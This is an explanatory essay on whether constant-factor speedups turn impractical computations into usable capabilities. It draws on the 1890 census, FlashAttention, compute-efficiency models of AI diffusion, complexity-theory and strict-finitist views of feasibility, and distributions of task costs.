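# When a constant-factor speedup turns an impractical computation into a usable capability

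## The argument and the terms it uses

A constant-factor speedup divides the time, cost or memory of a computation by a fixed number, such as 1.5 or 10, without changing how that quantity grows with the size of the problem. Such speedups are common and mostly unremarkable. The dispute is about computations that are possible in principle but a little too slow, expensive or memory-intensive for anyone to run.

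Suppose a company collects readings every midnight and needs a result from them by the next midnight, when new readings make the old ones obsolete. Its program takes 30 hours, so every result would arrive six hours late and the company has no reason to run it. If an engineer makes the program 1.5 times faster, it takes 20 hours and the company can use it every day, even though the output is the same as before. A speedup of 1.25 would have been just enough, since it cuts the running time to 24 hours, but a speedup of 1.2 would have been useless because the program would still take 25 hours.

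A limit is the deadline, budget or memory size that a computation must fit within to be useful to a given person or organisation. The company's limit is 24 hours. The feasibility threshold is the point where the computation's requirement equals the limit.

This example nearly happened in the United States. The government must hold a census every ten years, and clerks finished the tables for the 1880 census only in 1887, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing*. Estimates in the Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census* put the end of the 1890 count after the start of the 1900 one. So in 1888 the census authorities held a contest using old records from St Louis. Herman Hollerith, who stored each person's answers as holes in a card and counted the holes electrically, recorded the data in 72.5 hours, while his two rivals took 100.5 and 144.5. He then prepared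 it for tabulation in 5.5 hours, while they took 44.5 and 55.5. Over both stages, these timings from the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* make him between 1.9 and 2.6 times as fast as either rival. The 1890 count finished months early and far under budget, although the work still grew in proportion to the population because each person needed a card.

### Compute and the limits on it

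Compute is the amount of calculation a job takes, measured in operations, chip-hours or money. Some sources use the word more broadly, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) does when it includes hardware, software and data centres. An AI model uses compute in both training and inference. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers using examples. Inference, or running the model, applies those numbers to a new input. Training is often the most compute-intensive part of building a model, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US congressional commission on China wrote for lawmakers. But a developer pays for a training run once, while somebody pays for inference at every use. Saving compute in one does not necessarily save it in the other.

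Three resources can impose the limit.

- Time. People could have done the work of the early code-breaking computers, Pavlidis, in *Blazing Speed*, points out, but too late for the result to be useful. Pavlidis's other example is the credit card: if a clerk at a central office needed several minutes to record each transaction, few shops would take cards.
- Money. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.
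- Memory. A program that overruns its deadline by 1% is slightly late. A program that overruns a chip's memory by 1% usually stops, or has to fetch data from somewhere much slower.

### Growth with problem size

A requirement's size today is separate from how it grows as the problem gets larger. In the table, a linear method needs n steps for a problem of size n, a quadratic method needs n², and an exponential method needs 2ⁿ.

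| Problem size | Linear | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | about 1.1 trillion |

A constant factor is a multiplier in front of these expressions. If one program needs 10n² steps and another needs n², the second is ten times faster at every size, but doubling the problem size still quadruples the work for both. Theorists usually drop the multiplier and keep the growth law, because the growth law determines which method is faster for large enough problems. It also determines how much larger a problem a given speedup makes feasible. The threshold argument is about the multiplier at the problem sizes people care about.

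The same piece of engineering can save a constant factor in one resource and change how the use of another grows with input size. The standard example is *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022). A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, compares every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input with every other, so N tokens produce a table of N² entries. The usual program writes the whole table to the chip's main memory and reads it back. *FlashAttention* processes the table in blocks small enough for the much faster memory on the processor itself, keeps a few running totals, and never stores the whole table.

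On the language model GPT-2 medium, with 1,024 tokens of input, the method increased the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations because it recomputes some values instead of storing them. Traffic to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, a speedup of 5.7. Both the arithmetic and the traffic are still quadratic in N, the number of tokens. Dao and colleagues prove that the traffic falls from the order of Nd + N² to the order of N²d²/M, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token (64 in this test) and M is the size of the fast memory. Since d² is many times smaller than M, the multiplier on N² shrinks a great deal. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes the gain in the same terms.

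FlashAttention reduces running time by only a constant factor, but it reduces the extra memory from quadratic to linear in the number of tokens. At 65,536 tokens, the full table has about 4.3 billion entries. At two bytes each, that is 8.6 gigabytes for one of the model's sixteen parallel copies of the operation, and about 137 gigabytes if the program holds all sixteen at once. The chip in the test comes with 40 to 80 gigabytes.

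### Performance and capability

Pilz and colleagues use "performance" for a hard metric, such as a model's error in predicting the next word, and "capability" for a more qualitative measure, the real-world problems the model can solve. They write that capabilities may emerge abruptly, even though performance rises continuously with compute. For example, a language model whose next-word error falls smoothly may at some point become able to solve coding problems.

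A convenient working definition of a capability is a kind of task that a system can complete reliably enough to be useful, under a stated limit. Bengio and colleagues also include a limit in their definition, which covers what a system can do "in specific conditions". Under the working definition, a system either has a capability or lacks it, and much of the abruptness with which capabilities appear comes from this yes-or-no test. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes an especially sharp line, where a model can do every task up to a certain length, measured in hours of a skilled person's time, and no task beyond it. Real systems fail more gradually, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, picks a success rate of 50% and estimates the task length at which a model reaches it. A higher success rate would give a shorter length for the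 same model.

For this reason, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) urges evaluators to report success as a function of the compute a model may use, instead of a single score at one compute limit. The resulting plot is a capability curve, which shows readers how much a model can do within any limit they choose.

In AI, two easily confused thresholds often operate in series. The company with the 30-hour job faces a threshold in computing time, because its answer was good enough but arrived too late to be useful. A language model that cannot yet write a coherent sentence faces a threshold in quality. Pilz and colleagues link the two. Money pays for operations, more operations improve performance, and performance above some level yields what they call "Capability X". A training speedup therefore lets a developer reach higher performance on the same budget, which may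 bring the model past the quality threshold. They caution in a footnote that most such thresholds are gradual, and that coherent text came from a rapid but continuous improvement.

### The threshold argument

The argument itself runs as follows.

1. A computation is of use to a person or organisation only if it fits within that person's or organisation's limit.
2. Some valuable computations lie just beyond the limit.
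3. A bounded speedup brings those computations inside it.
4. So a bounded speedup can abruptly change what people do with machines.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made an early version of this argument. According to *In 1961 Dr. Richard W. Hamming Predicted The Harmful Effects*, a second-hand account on the blog Stuff Nobody Cares About, he observed in 1961 that a change of one order of magnitude in a technology (up to tenfold) produces fundamentally new effects. He said computers improved on hand calculation by at least six orders of magnitude.

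Given premise 2, premise 3 is arithmetic. If the limit is L and the speedup is s, the computations that become feasible are exactly those whose requirement was between L and s × L. For the company, a speedup of 1.5 helps only with jobs that used to take between 24 and 36 hours. Premise 2 is thus an empirical claim about how many valuable jobs fall in that range, and it could easily be false in a given field. Premise 1 seems safe, though people disagree about where the limit of "feasible" lies.

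### The more-compute reply

The objection is that the speedup created no new capability. Suppose a new method costs 1/s as much to run as the old one. Then the old method could already deliver, on a budget of s × B, anything the new method delivers on a budget of B. The engineer lowered the price of computations that were already possible, and an organisation with more money could already have had the results.

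This is an objection to premise 1. Someone who makes it can accept that valuable computations sit just past the company's limit, and that the speedup brought them inside. But they deny that we can learn anything about the computation from the limit, since it is a fact about one buyer and buyers differ. Premise 2 also strengthens the objection, which is awkward for the threshold argument. The closer a computation was to the threshold, the less extra money it would have taken to pay for it. In the worked case the shortfall was 25%. If a defender answers that the shortfall was really a thousandfold, "someone could simply have paid" becomes much less plausible, but then a speedup of 1.5 would not have closed the gap either.

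Researchers who measure AI progress already use units that fit the reply, because they express better algorithms as additional compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses "effective training compute", which counts better algorithms as the increase in raw computation that would have produced the same performance without them. A related measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the old method's compute divided by the new method's compute at equal performance. If the old method needs 10²⁴ operations and the new one matches it with a quarter of that, the gain is 4. The reply also has some support from forecasts and the historical record. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders to reach each new capability first, with smaller developers following as costs fall. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given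 test score has dropped fast, but that better algorithms contributed only modestly to the most capable models, which leaves a large role for spending.

The amount of compute that a better method saves can depend on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates algorithmic advances that help about equally at small and large scale from those that help little, or even hurt, at small scale but help a lot at large scale. Only the first kind behaves like a constant factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress belongs to the second kind, and that how large the progress appears depends on which older model is the baseline.

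"More compute" could be used to run more copies of a weak model or to train a stronger one. Tadepalli doubts that quantity can replace quality in research. On this view, no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This objection applies only to the first use of compute.

### Could have, would have, and suddenly

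Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one.

Whether someone could have done it earlier depends on the computation and the machines available. In the worked case, it depends on whether the job can be split between machines. If it divides cleanly, two machines finish in 15 hours. If it does not, the company can start the machines on alternate days and receive a result every 24 hours, but each result will still be 30 hours old. That delay would be acceptable for a payroll, but it makes the results useless to this company. Census counting splits very well, so in principle enough clerks could have done Hollerith's work.

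Whether someone would have done the computation depends on people's budgets and on whether they knew the result was worth having. Hamming (1997), in *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, recalls a meeting at which he and his colleagues agreed that 18 IBM 701 computers would saturate the market for many years. They were badly wrong because they had thought only about the calculations they were already doing. Nobody raises a budget for a use that nobody has imagined, so there may be decades in which someone could have done a computation but nobody would have.

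Whether the change looks sudden on a graph depends on what is on the horizontal axis and whose use the curve tracks. Suppose the company's speedup arrives as ten improvements of 4% each. The job still goes from useless to useful at a single step, the sixth, when its running time drops from 24.7 hours to 23.7. But if a thousand companies have different deadlines, they cross their thresholds at different steps, and total use climbs smoothly.

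Accepting the first claim therefore leaves the other two open. The company could have rented a faster machine on Monday, but it still went from no results to daily results on Tuesday. The evidence on the three claims comes from the theory of growth and parallel machines, case histories such as weather forecasting, experiments that hold a method fixed and vary its compute, prices and delays in deployed systems, and surveys of AI progress.

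## Whether a computation too costly to run is a capability

Under the more-compute reply, a computation is possible if anyone could pay for it, while under the threshold argument it must fit within one person's limit. Which is right depends largely on the definition of "possible in practice", and computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several.

### Polynomial time as a definition of "feasible"

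The standard definition of feasibility in computer science comes from two 1965 papers, one by Alan Cobham and one by Jack Edmonds. According to the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, a problem is feasible if some program solves it in polynomial time, which means at most a constant times nᶜ steps for an input of size n, where c is a fixed number. A problem whose best program needs 2ⁿ steps is infeasible.

If a feasible problem is defined as one that can be solved in polynomial time, no constant-factor speedup can turn an infeasible problem into a feasible one, because a program that needs a trillion times n² steps is just as polynomial as one that needs n². The definition also leaves out the size of the exponent and the size of the inputs that people actually have. A program that needs n²⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible, although an input of size 2 would take it about 10⁶⁰ steps, while a program that needs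 2 to the power n/100,000 steps counts as infeasible, although it would finish an input of size one million in 1,024 steps.

*Strict Finitism's Unrequited Love for Computational Complexity* (Arteche, 2021) gives the example of chess. There are roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games, and a program that checked them all would determine whether White can force a win. Because the size of the board is fixed, 10¹²⁰ is a constant, so theorists must class the problem as easy. A machine that checked a billion billion games per second would need 10¹⁰² seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

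Arteche concludes that complexity theory is about whether a problem has structure that lets a program avoid trying every case, and not really about physical resources. For example, a program can find out whether a round trip can use every link of a connected network exactly once by checking whether an even number of links meet at each point. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a round trip that visits every point exactly once. This difference is a fact about networks, and it would remain if computers were a thousand times faster.

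### Galactic algorithms

*Galactic Algorithms* (Lipton, 2010) describes methods that scale very well with input size but that nobody uses to compute anything. The computer scientist Ken Regan came up with the name. One example comes from Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour, whose work on networks yields polynomial-time tests for certain forbidden patterns. The constants in these tests are so large that the theorist David Johnson joked that, for any network that would fit in the known universe, he would prefer a running time that grows as the 70th power of the network's size to a constant one, if the constant were one of Robertson and Seymour's.

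Lipton also listed Volker Strassen's method for multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers), and readers objected. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps for a table with n rows, and Strassen's takes about n²·⁸¹. Michael Mitzenmacher, whose students program both every year, replied that Strassen's method is faster from a few dozen rows upwards. Others answered that the students were comparing Strassen's method with a sloppy version of the ordinary one. Neel Krishnaswami estimated that an afternoon of tuning makes the ordinary method about ten times faster, and another commenter calculated that with a tenfold speedup it stays faster than Strassen's until the tables reach 155,201 rows. This comparison is a little unfair, since programmers can tune Strassen's method too. Still, the constant factor could easily matter more than the exponent for most people who multiply matrices.

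A galactic algorithm counts as feasible under the Cobham–Edmonds thesis but is impractical to run. How far this weakens the more-compute reply depends on how much more compute the algorithm needs. With the Robertson and Seymour constants, no amount of money could have bought enough, so the reply is false. But Lipton expects some galactic algorithms to become usable as researchers refine them or as computers change. One reader suggested Craig Gentry's encryption scheme, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, as an example. Jonathan Katz pointed out that somebody had already got it running, though not efficiently. The reply is right in that case, because the scheme needed a lot of compute and someone supplied it.

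### If n steps are feasible, so are n + 1

An alternative is to ignore growth and call a computation feasible if it has few enough steps for somebody to carry out. This definition leads to the sorites paradox. One step is feasible, and adding one more step never seems to make a feasible computation infeasible, so any number of steps would be feasible, including 10¹²⁰. The paradox is named after the Greek word for a heap, because one grain never seems to make the difference between a heap and a few grains of sand.

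In 1975 the philosopher Michael Dummett used the paradox against strict finitism, the view that mathematics extends only as far as people can in practice count, write and check. Magidor's *Strict Finitism Refuted?* (2007) sets out the argument. Call a number n checkable if a person could in practice check a proof of n steps. Dummett takes the strict finitist to accept that n + 1 is checkable whenever n is, and that 10¹⁰⁰ is not checkable. But starting from 1 and applying the first claim repeatedly leads to the conclusion that 10¹⁰⁰ is checkable, which contradicts the second. The strict finitist can dismiss this argument, however, because nobody could check an argument with 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

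So Dummett found a shorter argument. Take a number M that is not checkable, although M − 100 is. Call n "small" if n + 100 is checkable. Then 1 is small, and n + 1 is small whenever n is. After M − 100 steps, which is few enough to check, the argument concludes that M − 100 is small, which means that M is checkable after all.

Magidor has two answers. One is to deny that n + 1 is always checkable when n is. If you keep adding grains to one side of a balance, some grain will certainly tip it, whereas philosophers can argue about whether a single grain ever turns a non-heap into a heap. Checking proofs is like the balance, because reading speed and the length of a life set a definite limit, even if nobody can say exactly where it is. The other answer is to grant the premise but question the number 100, which may be too small to stretch from a number that is definitely checkable to one that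 definitely is not. Dummett would then substitute a larger number, but a number large enough might itself be uncheckable, in which case 1 is not small and the argument cannot start. Not all of Magidor's counterarguments succeed, according to *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism* (2019), but the threshold argument needs only the comparison with a balance.

Dean (2018), in *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites*, keeps both the premise about n + 1 and ordinary logic by using nonstandard models of arithmetic, which are number systems with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Arteche explains the underlying result, which the logician Georg Kreisel proved. If you add to arithmetic the premise about n + 1 and the claim that 2²⁰⁰ is infeasible, you get a contradiction. If you claim only that some infeasible number exists, without naming it, you don't, because that number can be one of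 the extra elements, which nobody can reach by counting up from 0. Every ordinary number is feasible in Kreisel's theory, even 10¹²⁰, so although the theory is consistent, it doesn't help a company with a 30-hour job and a 24-hour deadline.

Gorbow and Linnebo (2026) return to polynomial time in *Feasible constructivism*, proposing that a construction is possible in practice if the number of steps it takes is bounded by a polynomial in the size of its input. This puts them between strict finitists, who accept only constructions within a fixed limit on resources, and intuitionists, who accept any construction that is possible in principle. They support the proposal with a system of arithmetic that Sam Buss devised in the 1980s. In a precise sense, the functions that can be proved in this system to have a value for every input are exactly those computable in polynomial time.

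The sorites disappears because the polynomial bound has no fixed last step. A polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time if it takes one more step, but also if it takes a thousand times as many, so the proposal removes the paradox by removing feasibility thresholds altogether. Gorbow and Linnebo dislike fixed ceilings because a ceiling reflects one particular agent's situation and has no general explanatory power. That is a good reason in the philosophy of mathematics, but the threshold argument is about the situations of particular agents, so assessing it requires fixed ceilings.

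### Sharp limits and blurred ones

Strict finitists can also reply that feasibility is relative rather than vague, which suits the threshold argument better. Arteche explains on their behalf that we can say whether a computation is feasible once we specify the limit it must fit within. That limit can even be the whole universe. The mathematician Brian Rotman estimated that an ideal computer could count to about 10⁹⁶ before it used up all the energy in the visible universe, which leaves the chess program short by a factor of 10²⁴.

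The company with the 24-hour deadline has a much tighter limit, but it is just as definite. If its machine performs a billion steps per second, it can complete 86.4 trillion steps in that time and no more. The premise that n + 1 steps are feasible whenever n steps are is therefore false for this company when n is 86.4 trillion, and memory limits are just as exact.

Other limits are vague. A manager may find another 5% in the budget, a customer may forgive a short delay, and the same program may take longer on some days than on others. Suppose the company would certainly use a result that took 22 hours and certainly ignore one that took 26, with no definite answer for times in between. The speedup of 1.5 cuts the time to 20 hours, so the vagueness doesn't matter. The speedup of 1.2 cuts it only to 25 hours, which leaves it unclear whether the company has gained anything.

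Vagueness is a bigger problem for claims that a single improvement made a computation useful. If the company speeds the job up by 4% at a time, the fourth improvement brings the running time into the range where it is unclear whether the job is useful, and the eighth takes it out. The job still goes from useless to useful, but not at any one step.

### What it is for a model to have a capability

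The discussion so far has been about what someone can do with a limited budget, but the more-compute reply is often about what a system can do. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines an AI system's capability as what it can do under a stated evaluation protocol. If the protocol fixes the compute budget, success with 1,000 times as much compute does not count, because it falls under a different protocol.

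Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, are more permissive. They start from philosophical work on human abilities, which says, very roughly, that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model counts as trying to do a task when that best explains its output.

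This rules out lucky successes. Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 but also instructs it to answer 57 whatever the question. The model will give the right answer without adding. If it were adding, its answer would change when the user replaced 23 with 24 and stay the same when the user replaced the plus sign with the word "plus".

For a language model, the background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for choosing each output word. For a human expert who sorts Ming vases from forgeries, they include the lighting and how long he may look at each vase. Time is therefore one of the conditions that can vary. On this general reading, a system has a capability if it would succeed under at least one set of conditions, so a model that would succeed with 1,000 times as much computation already has the capability.

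Harding and Sharadin also identify a model by its architecture and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), not by the hardware that runs it. So on their view, neither a faster chip nor a program like FlashAttention, which computes the same function as standard attention, gives a model new capabilities. All of this supports the more-compute reply, within limits.

For a larger compute budget to give a model a capability, it has to make the model itself reliable. A program that picks words at random will eventually write a correct proof of any theorem that has one, but the hard part is finding that proof in the gibberish, which the program doesn't do. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is harder to classify. In 1,000 attempts, it has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. If a proof checker can pick out the successes, the larger budget produces a reliable system. Otherwise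 it produces 1,000 answers, about five of them right. Harding and Sharadin would treat sufficiently elaborate machinery around a model as part of a new model, so the capability may belong to the model and the checker together.

The budget also has to be for running the model, because spending 1,000 times as much on training would produce different parameters, and hence a different model. Harding and Sharadin make a partial exception when a model succeeds after very little further training compared with the original amount. They take this as indirect evidence that the model had the ability all along, and suggest that the compute needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. Success that required 1,000 times the original training would not be evidence that the model already had the ability.

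They also recognise a narrower kind of ability, specific to the setting where people use the model. To assess it, an evaluator holds fixed whatever the user cannot change. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful output, the model behind it keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the specific one, much as a person who can break vases cannot break one in thick bubble wrap. A budget that the user cannot raise likewise removes the specific ability to run a computation that exceeds it, and a speedup can restore that ability by bringing the computation within budget.

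Harding and Sharadin leave to another paper the further question of what a person can do by using a model. The threshold argument is about that question. Even if the company's program had the general ability all along, the company can correctly say that it could not get a result in time.

### The same speedup for three actors

Pilz and colleagues put their chain from money to operations to performance into equations. If an actor spends i on training, hardware prices determine the number of operations it buys, b = H(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines the model's performance, p = A(b). Putting these together gives

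p = A(H(i)) = C(i),

where C is what they call compute efficiency. As hardware and algorithms improve from year t to year t + 1, Cₜ₊₁(i) > Cₜ(i).

When a computation gets cheaper, more actors can afford a given level of performance, which is called the access effect. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price. Each actor also gets better performance for the same spending, which is called the performance effect.

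Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and an individual, who all want a model with Capability X. Their illustration has no figures, so suppose that the three can spend $100 million, $10 million and $100,000, and that such a model costs $200 million to train. Then a series of new methods arrives, each of which cuts the cost of training to a third at every scale for everyone.

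| Speedups so far | Cost of Capability X | Who can newly afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | nobody |
| 1 | $67 million | the large investor |
| 2 | $22 million | nobody |
| 3 | $7.4 million | the secondary actor |
| 4 | $2.5 million | nobody |
| 5 | $820,000 | nobody |
| 6 | $270,000 | nobody |
| 7 | $91,000 | the individual |

Each row after the first shows the result of one more speedup of the same size. The first speedup makes Capability X available for the first time. The third and seventh each extend it to someone who lacked it, and the other four give nobody new access to it. Those four may still matter because of the performance effect. After the second speedup, for example, the large investor can train a model that would have cost $900 million by the original method. If some Capability Y cost $500 million by that method, the second speedup makes Y available for the first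 time, even though it doesn't widen access to X.

The more-compute reply is much more convincing for the large investor than for the individual. At the start, the large investor could have had Capability X by doubling its budget, and large developers do increase their spending that much. Pilz and colleagues cite a reported cost of up to $100 million for training GPT-4, about twenty times the figure for GPT-3. The individual would have needed 2,000 times as much money, so for them the reply is true only in the sense that someone else could have paid for the compute.

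Some speedups do almost nothing for leading developers with large budgets. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so these developers gain very little from training a better one, though cheaper training still helps other developers catch up.

The table also assumes that everyone gets each speedup at once and can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop both assumptions later. If a developer keeps a method secret, the cost of training falls only for that developer. OpenAI, for example, published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. But a large investor can sell access to its model over the internet or release the parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. The individual then doesn't need to wait for the seventh speedup and has to pay only for access or for running the model.

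## How much a fixed speedup brings within reach

Of the seven equal speedups in the example of the three investors, only three brought Capability X to someone new. In symbols, a speedup of s makes a task newly usable exactly when its cost by the old method, C, was above the limit L but at most s times as large:

L < C ≤ sL.

Taking logarithms gives

log L < log C ≤ log L + log s.

On a logarithmic scale, a speedup by a factor of s brings within reach a range of computations just above the old limit, and the width of that range is log s regardless of the limit. A tenfold speedup adds one order of magnitude for both a student with $100 and a laboratory with $100 million, while a speedup of 1.5 adds about 0.18 orders of magnitude. How much the speedup matters depends on which computations fall in the added range.

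### Larger versions of the same problem

The computations that a speedup brings within reach are often bigger versions of ones people already run. OpenDSA's *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that most people who get a faster computer use it to run a bigger problem rather than to finish the same one sooner. Someone who used to sort 10,000 records during a lunch break will want to sort 100,000 in the same break.

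How much bigger the problem can be depends on how its cost grows. Suppose a problem of size n costs c × n^k, where c and k are fixed. The largest size within the limit satisfies c × n^k = L, so it is (L/c)^(1/k). A speedup of s replaces c with c/s, and the largest size becomes

(sL/c)^(1/k) = s^(1/k) × (L/c)^(1/k).

If a computation of size n takes time c × nᵏ, a speedup of s multiplies the largest size that fits within a time limit L by s^(1/k), whatever c and L are. If it takes time c × 2ⁿ instead, the largest size goes from log₂(L/c) to log₂(sL/c), which is log₂(L/c) + log₂(s), so the speedup adds a fixed amount to the size rather than multiplying it.

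The table gives the results for a tenfold speedup. The last two columns show the largest problem that can be solved in an hour if each step takes a microsecond before the speedup.

| Cost grows as | Gain in size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 times | 3.6 billion | 36 billion |
| n² | 3.16 times | 60,000 | about 190,000 |
| n³ | 2.15 times | 1,532 | 3,301 |
| 2ⁿ | 3.32 more units | 31 | 35 |

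Even much larger speedups add little to the problem size in the bottom row. *Understanding Time Complexity*, a UBC course page, reproduces a table from a 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson. In that table, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle quadratic problems 31.6 times as large, but exponential problems only 9.97 units larger.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined 113 algorithm families considered important in textbooks and found that 31% began with running times that grew exponentially or faster. They write that for these, a problem of size 100 is often infeasible even on a modern computer. In the table's example, solving a problem of that size in an hour would take a speedup of about 3.5 × 10²⁰, which is more than any realistic constant factor. Sherry and Thompson conclude that moving to an algorithm with polynomial growth makes a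 problem tractable in a way that no hardware improvement could.

For exponential problems, a fixed speedup helps only people whose problem was just a few units too large to solve before. For example, it could make it feasible to search every combination of 34 yes-or-no choices, but not 40.

### Many tasks with different costs

Most people care about many tasks, not one task in many sizes. Let F(x) be the share of tasks whose log cost is at most x. The usable share is F(log L) before the speedup and F(log sL) after it, so the newly usable share is

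F(log sL) − F(log L).

For a firm deciding which jobs to automate, L might be the current worker's wage, which would vary by job. If all tasks share one limit, how much a speedup brings within reach depends on s, where the limit lies, and how widely the costs vary.

Suppose that log₁₀ of the computation each task needs follows a normal distribution, with the limit at the median, so that half of the tasks are already usable. A threefold speedup raises the limit by log₁₀(3), or 0.477 orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation is 2 orders of magnitude, about two-thirds of tasks need between a hundredth and a hundred times the median amount of computation. The speedup then raises the limit by 0.24 standard deviations and the usable share from 50% to 59%. If the standard deviation is only 0.25 orders of magnitude, about two-thirds of tasks are within a factor of 1.8 of the median. The same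 speedup then raises the limit by 1.9 standard deviations and the usable share to 97%.

In another case, the limit starts at a tenth of the median running time, and several threefold speedups follow one after another.

| Threefold speedups so far | Usable share, standard deviation 2 | Usable share, standard deviation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 2% |
| 2 | 49% | 43% |
| 3 | 59% | 96% |
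| 4 | 68% | 100% |

When tasks vary widely in the computation they need, each speedup makes about another 9% of all tasks usable. When they need similar amounts, the first speedup adds very few, but the next two make nearly all of them usable. Someone who judged the technology by the first speedup would therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a second one of the same size.

Mixed-integer programming offers one example of how widely costs vary in practice. It means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, as in timetables and delivery routes. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) describes Lodi's comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver. On the same hardware, with a time limit of 30,000 seconds, the old version solved 15.0% of 1,852 problems and the new one solved 67.1%.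 The average speedup was a factor of 67.9.

If every problem had sped up by a factor of exactly 67.9, and log costs followed a normal distribution, those two shares would imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 orders of magnitude. If the limit were at the median cost, a threefold speedup would then bring about 15% of problems within it. This is a rough estimate, because problems that were already quick generally gained little and hard ones gained a lot. The average probably understates the true speedup too, since the old version failed to finish most of the problems and nobody knows how long it would have taken. A larger true speedup would imply a wider spread of costs and a smaller gain from tripling the speed.

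The computation required also depends on the method, so the same faster computer can help some programs much more than others. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran six SAT solvers on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. A SAT solver looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. The test used 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds for each.

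| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Grasp and MapleSat19 solved about the same number of problems on the old computer. On a computer twenty years newer, Grasp solved three more and MapleSat19 solved 118 more. The new computer also had 128 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.5, so speed may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a solver's score at one time limit gives almost no information about how many more problems it would solve with slightly more time.

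Koch and colleagues also have evidence on the more-compute reply. They write that, given enough time, the old solvers could handle nearly all the linear programs that the new ones can, except for some very large cases. Linear programs are simpler than mixed-integer problems because they don't require whole-number solutions, and the reply is correct for them, apart from those very large cases. But no old solver could solve 149 of the mixed-integer problems in a standard benchmark within 24 hours, even on a modern computer, and the new solvers can. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), these problems make up 62% of the benchmark and now take 104 seconds on average. That makes the new solvers at least 830 times as fast on a typical problem of this kind, so most of these problems were probably far from the threshold, and a speedup of 1.5 or 3 would not have brought them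 within reach.

### When the total jumps

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt makes the clearest case for a smooth total, arguing that research fields with many unrelated problems tend to have logarithmic returns, so each doubling of resources brings roughly the same benefit. The argument assumes that difficulties range fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable. One of the paper's examples is a field of 100 problems, each 1.05 times as hard as the one before. If there is a limit on what anyone can spend on a single problem, tripling that limit brings another 22 or 23 problems within reach, wherever on the list it started, until the list runs out.

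Smooth averages can therefore hide many abrupt changes. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer programming problems on which solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, with surprising regularity. The paper partly attributes this regularity to the measure combining many problems of varying difficulty. A company that needed to solve only one of those problems could have gone fifteen years without an answer and then got one after a single software update.

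Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a neural network learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, starting with those that are useful most often. If the nth skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/n^(α+1), where α is a positive constant, and the training a skill needs is inversely proportional to its frequency, then reaching the nth skill takes training proportional to n^(α+1). This is the polynomial case from before, with k = α + 1. For α = 0.4, a tenfold speedup in training multiplies the number of skills learned by 10^(1/1.4), or about 5.2. The network's error above its lowest achievable level is proportional to n^(−α), so it falls by about half.

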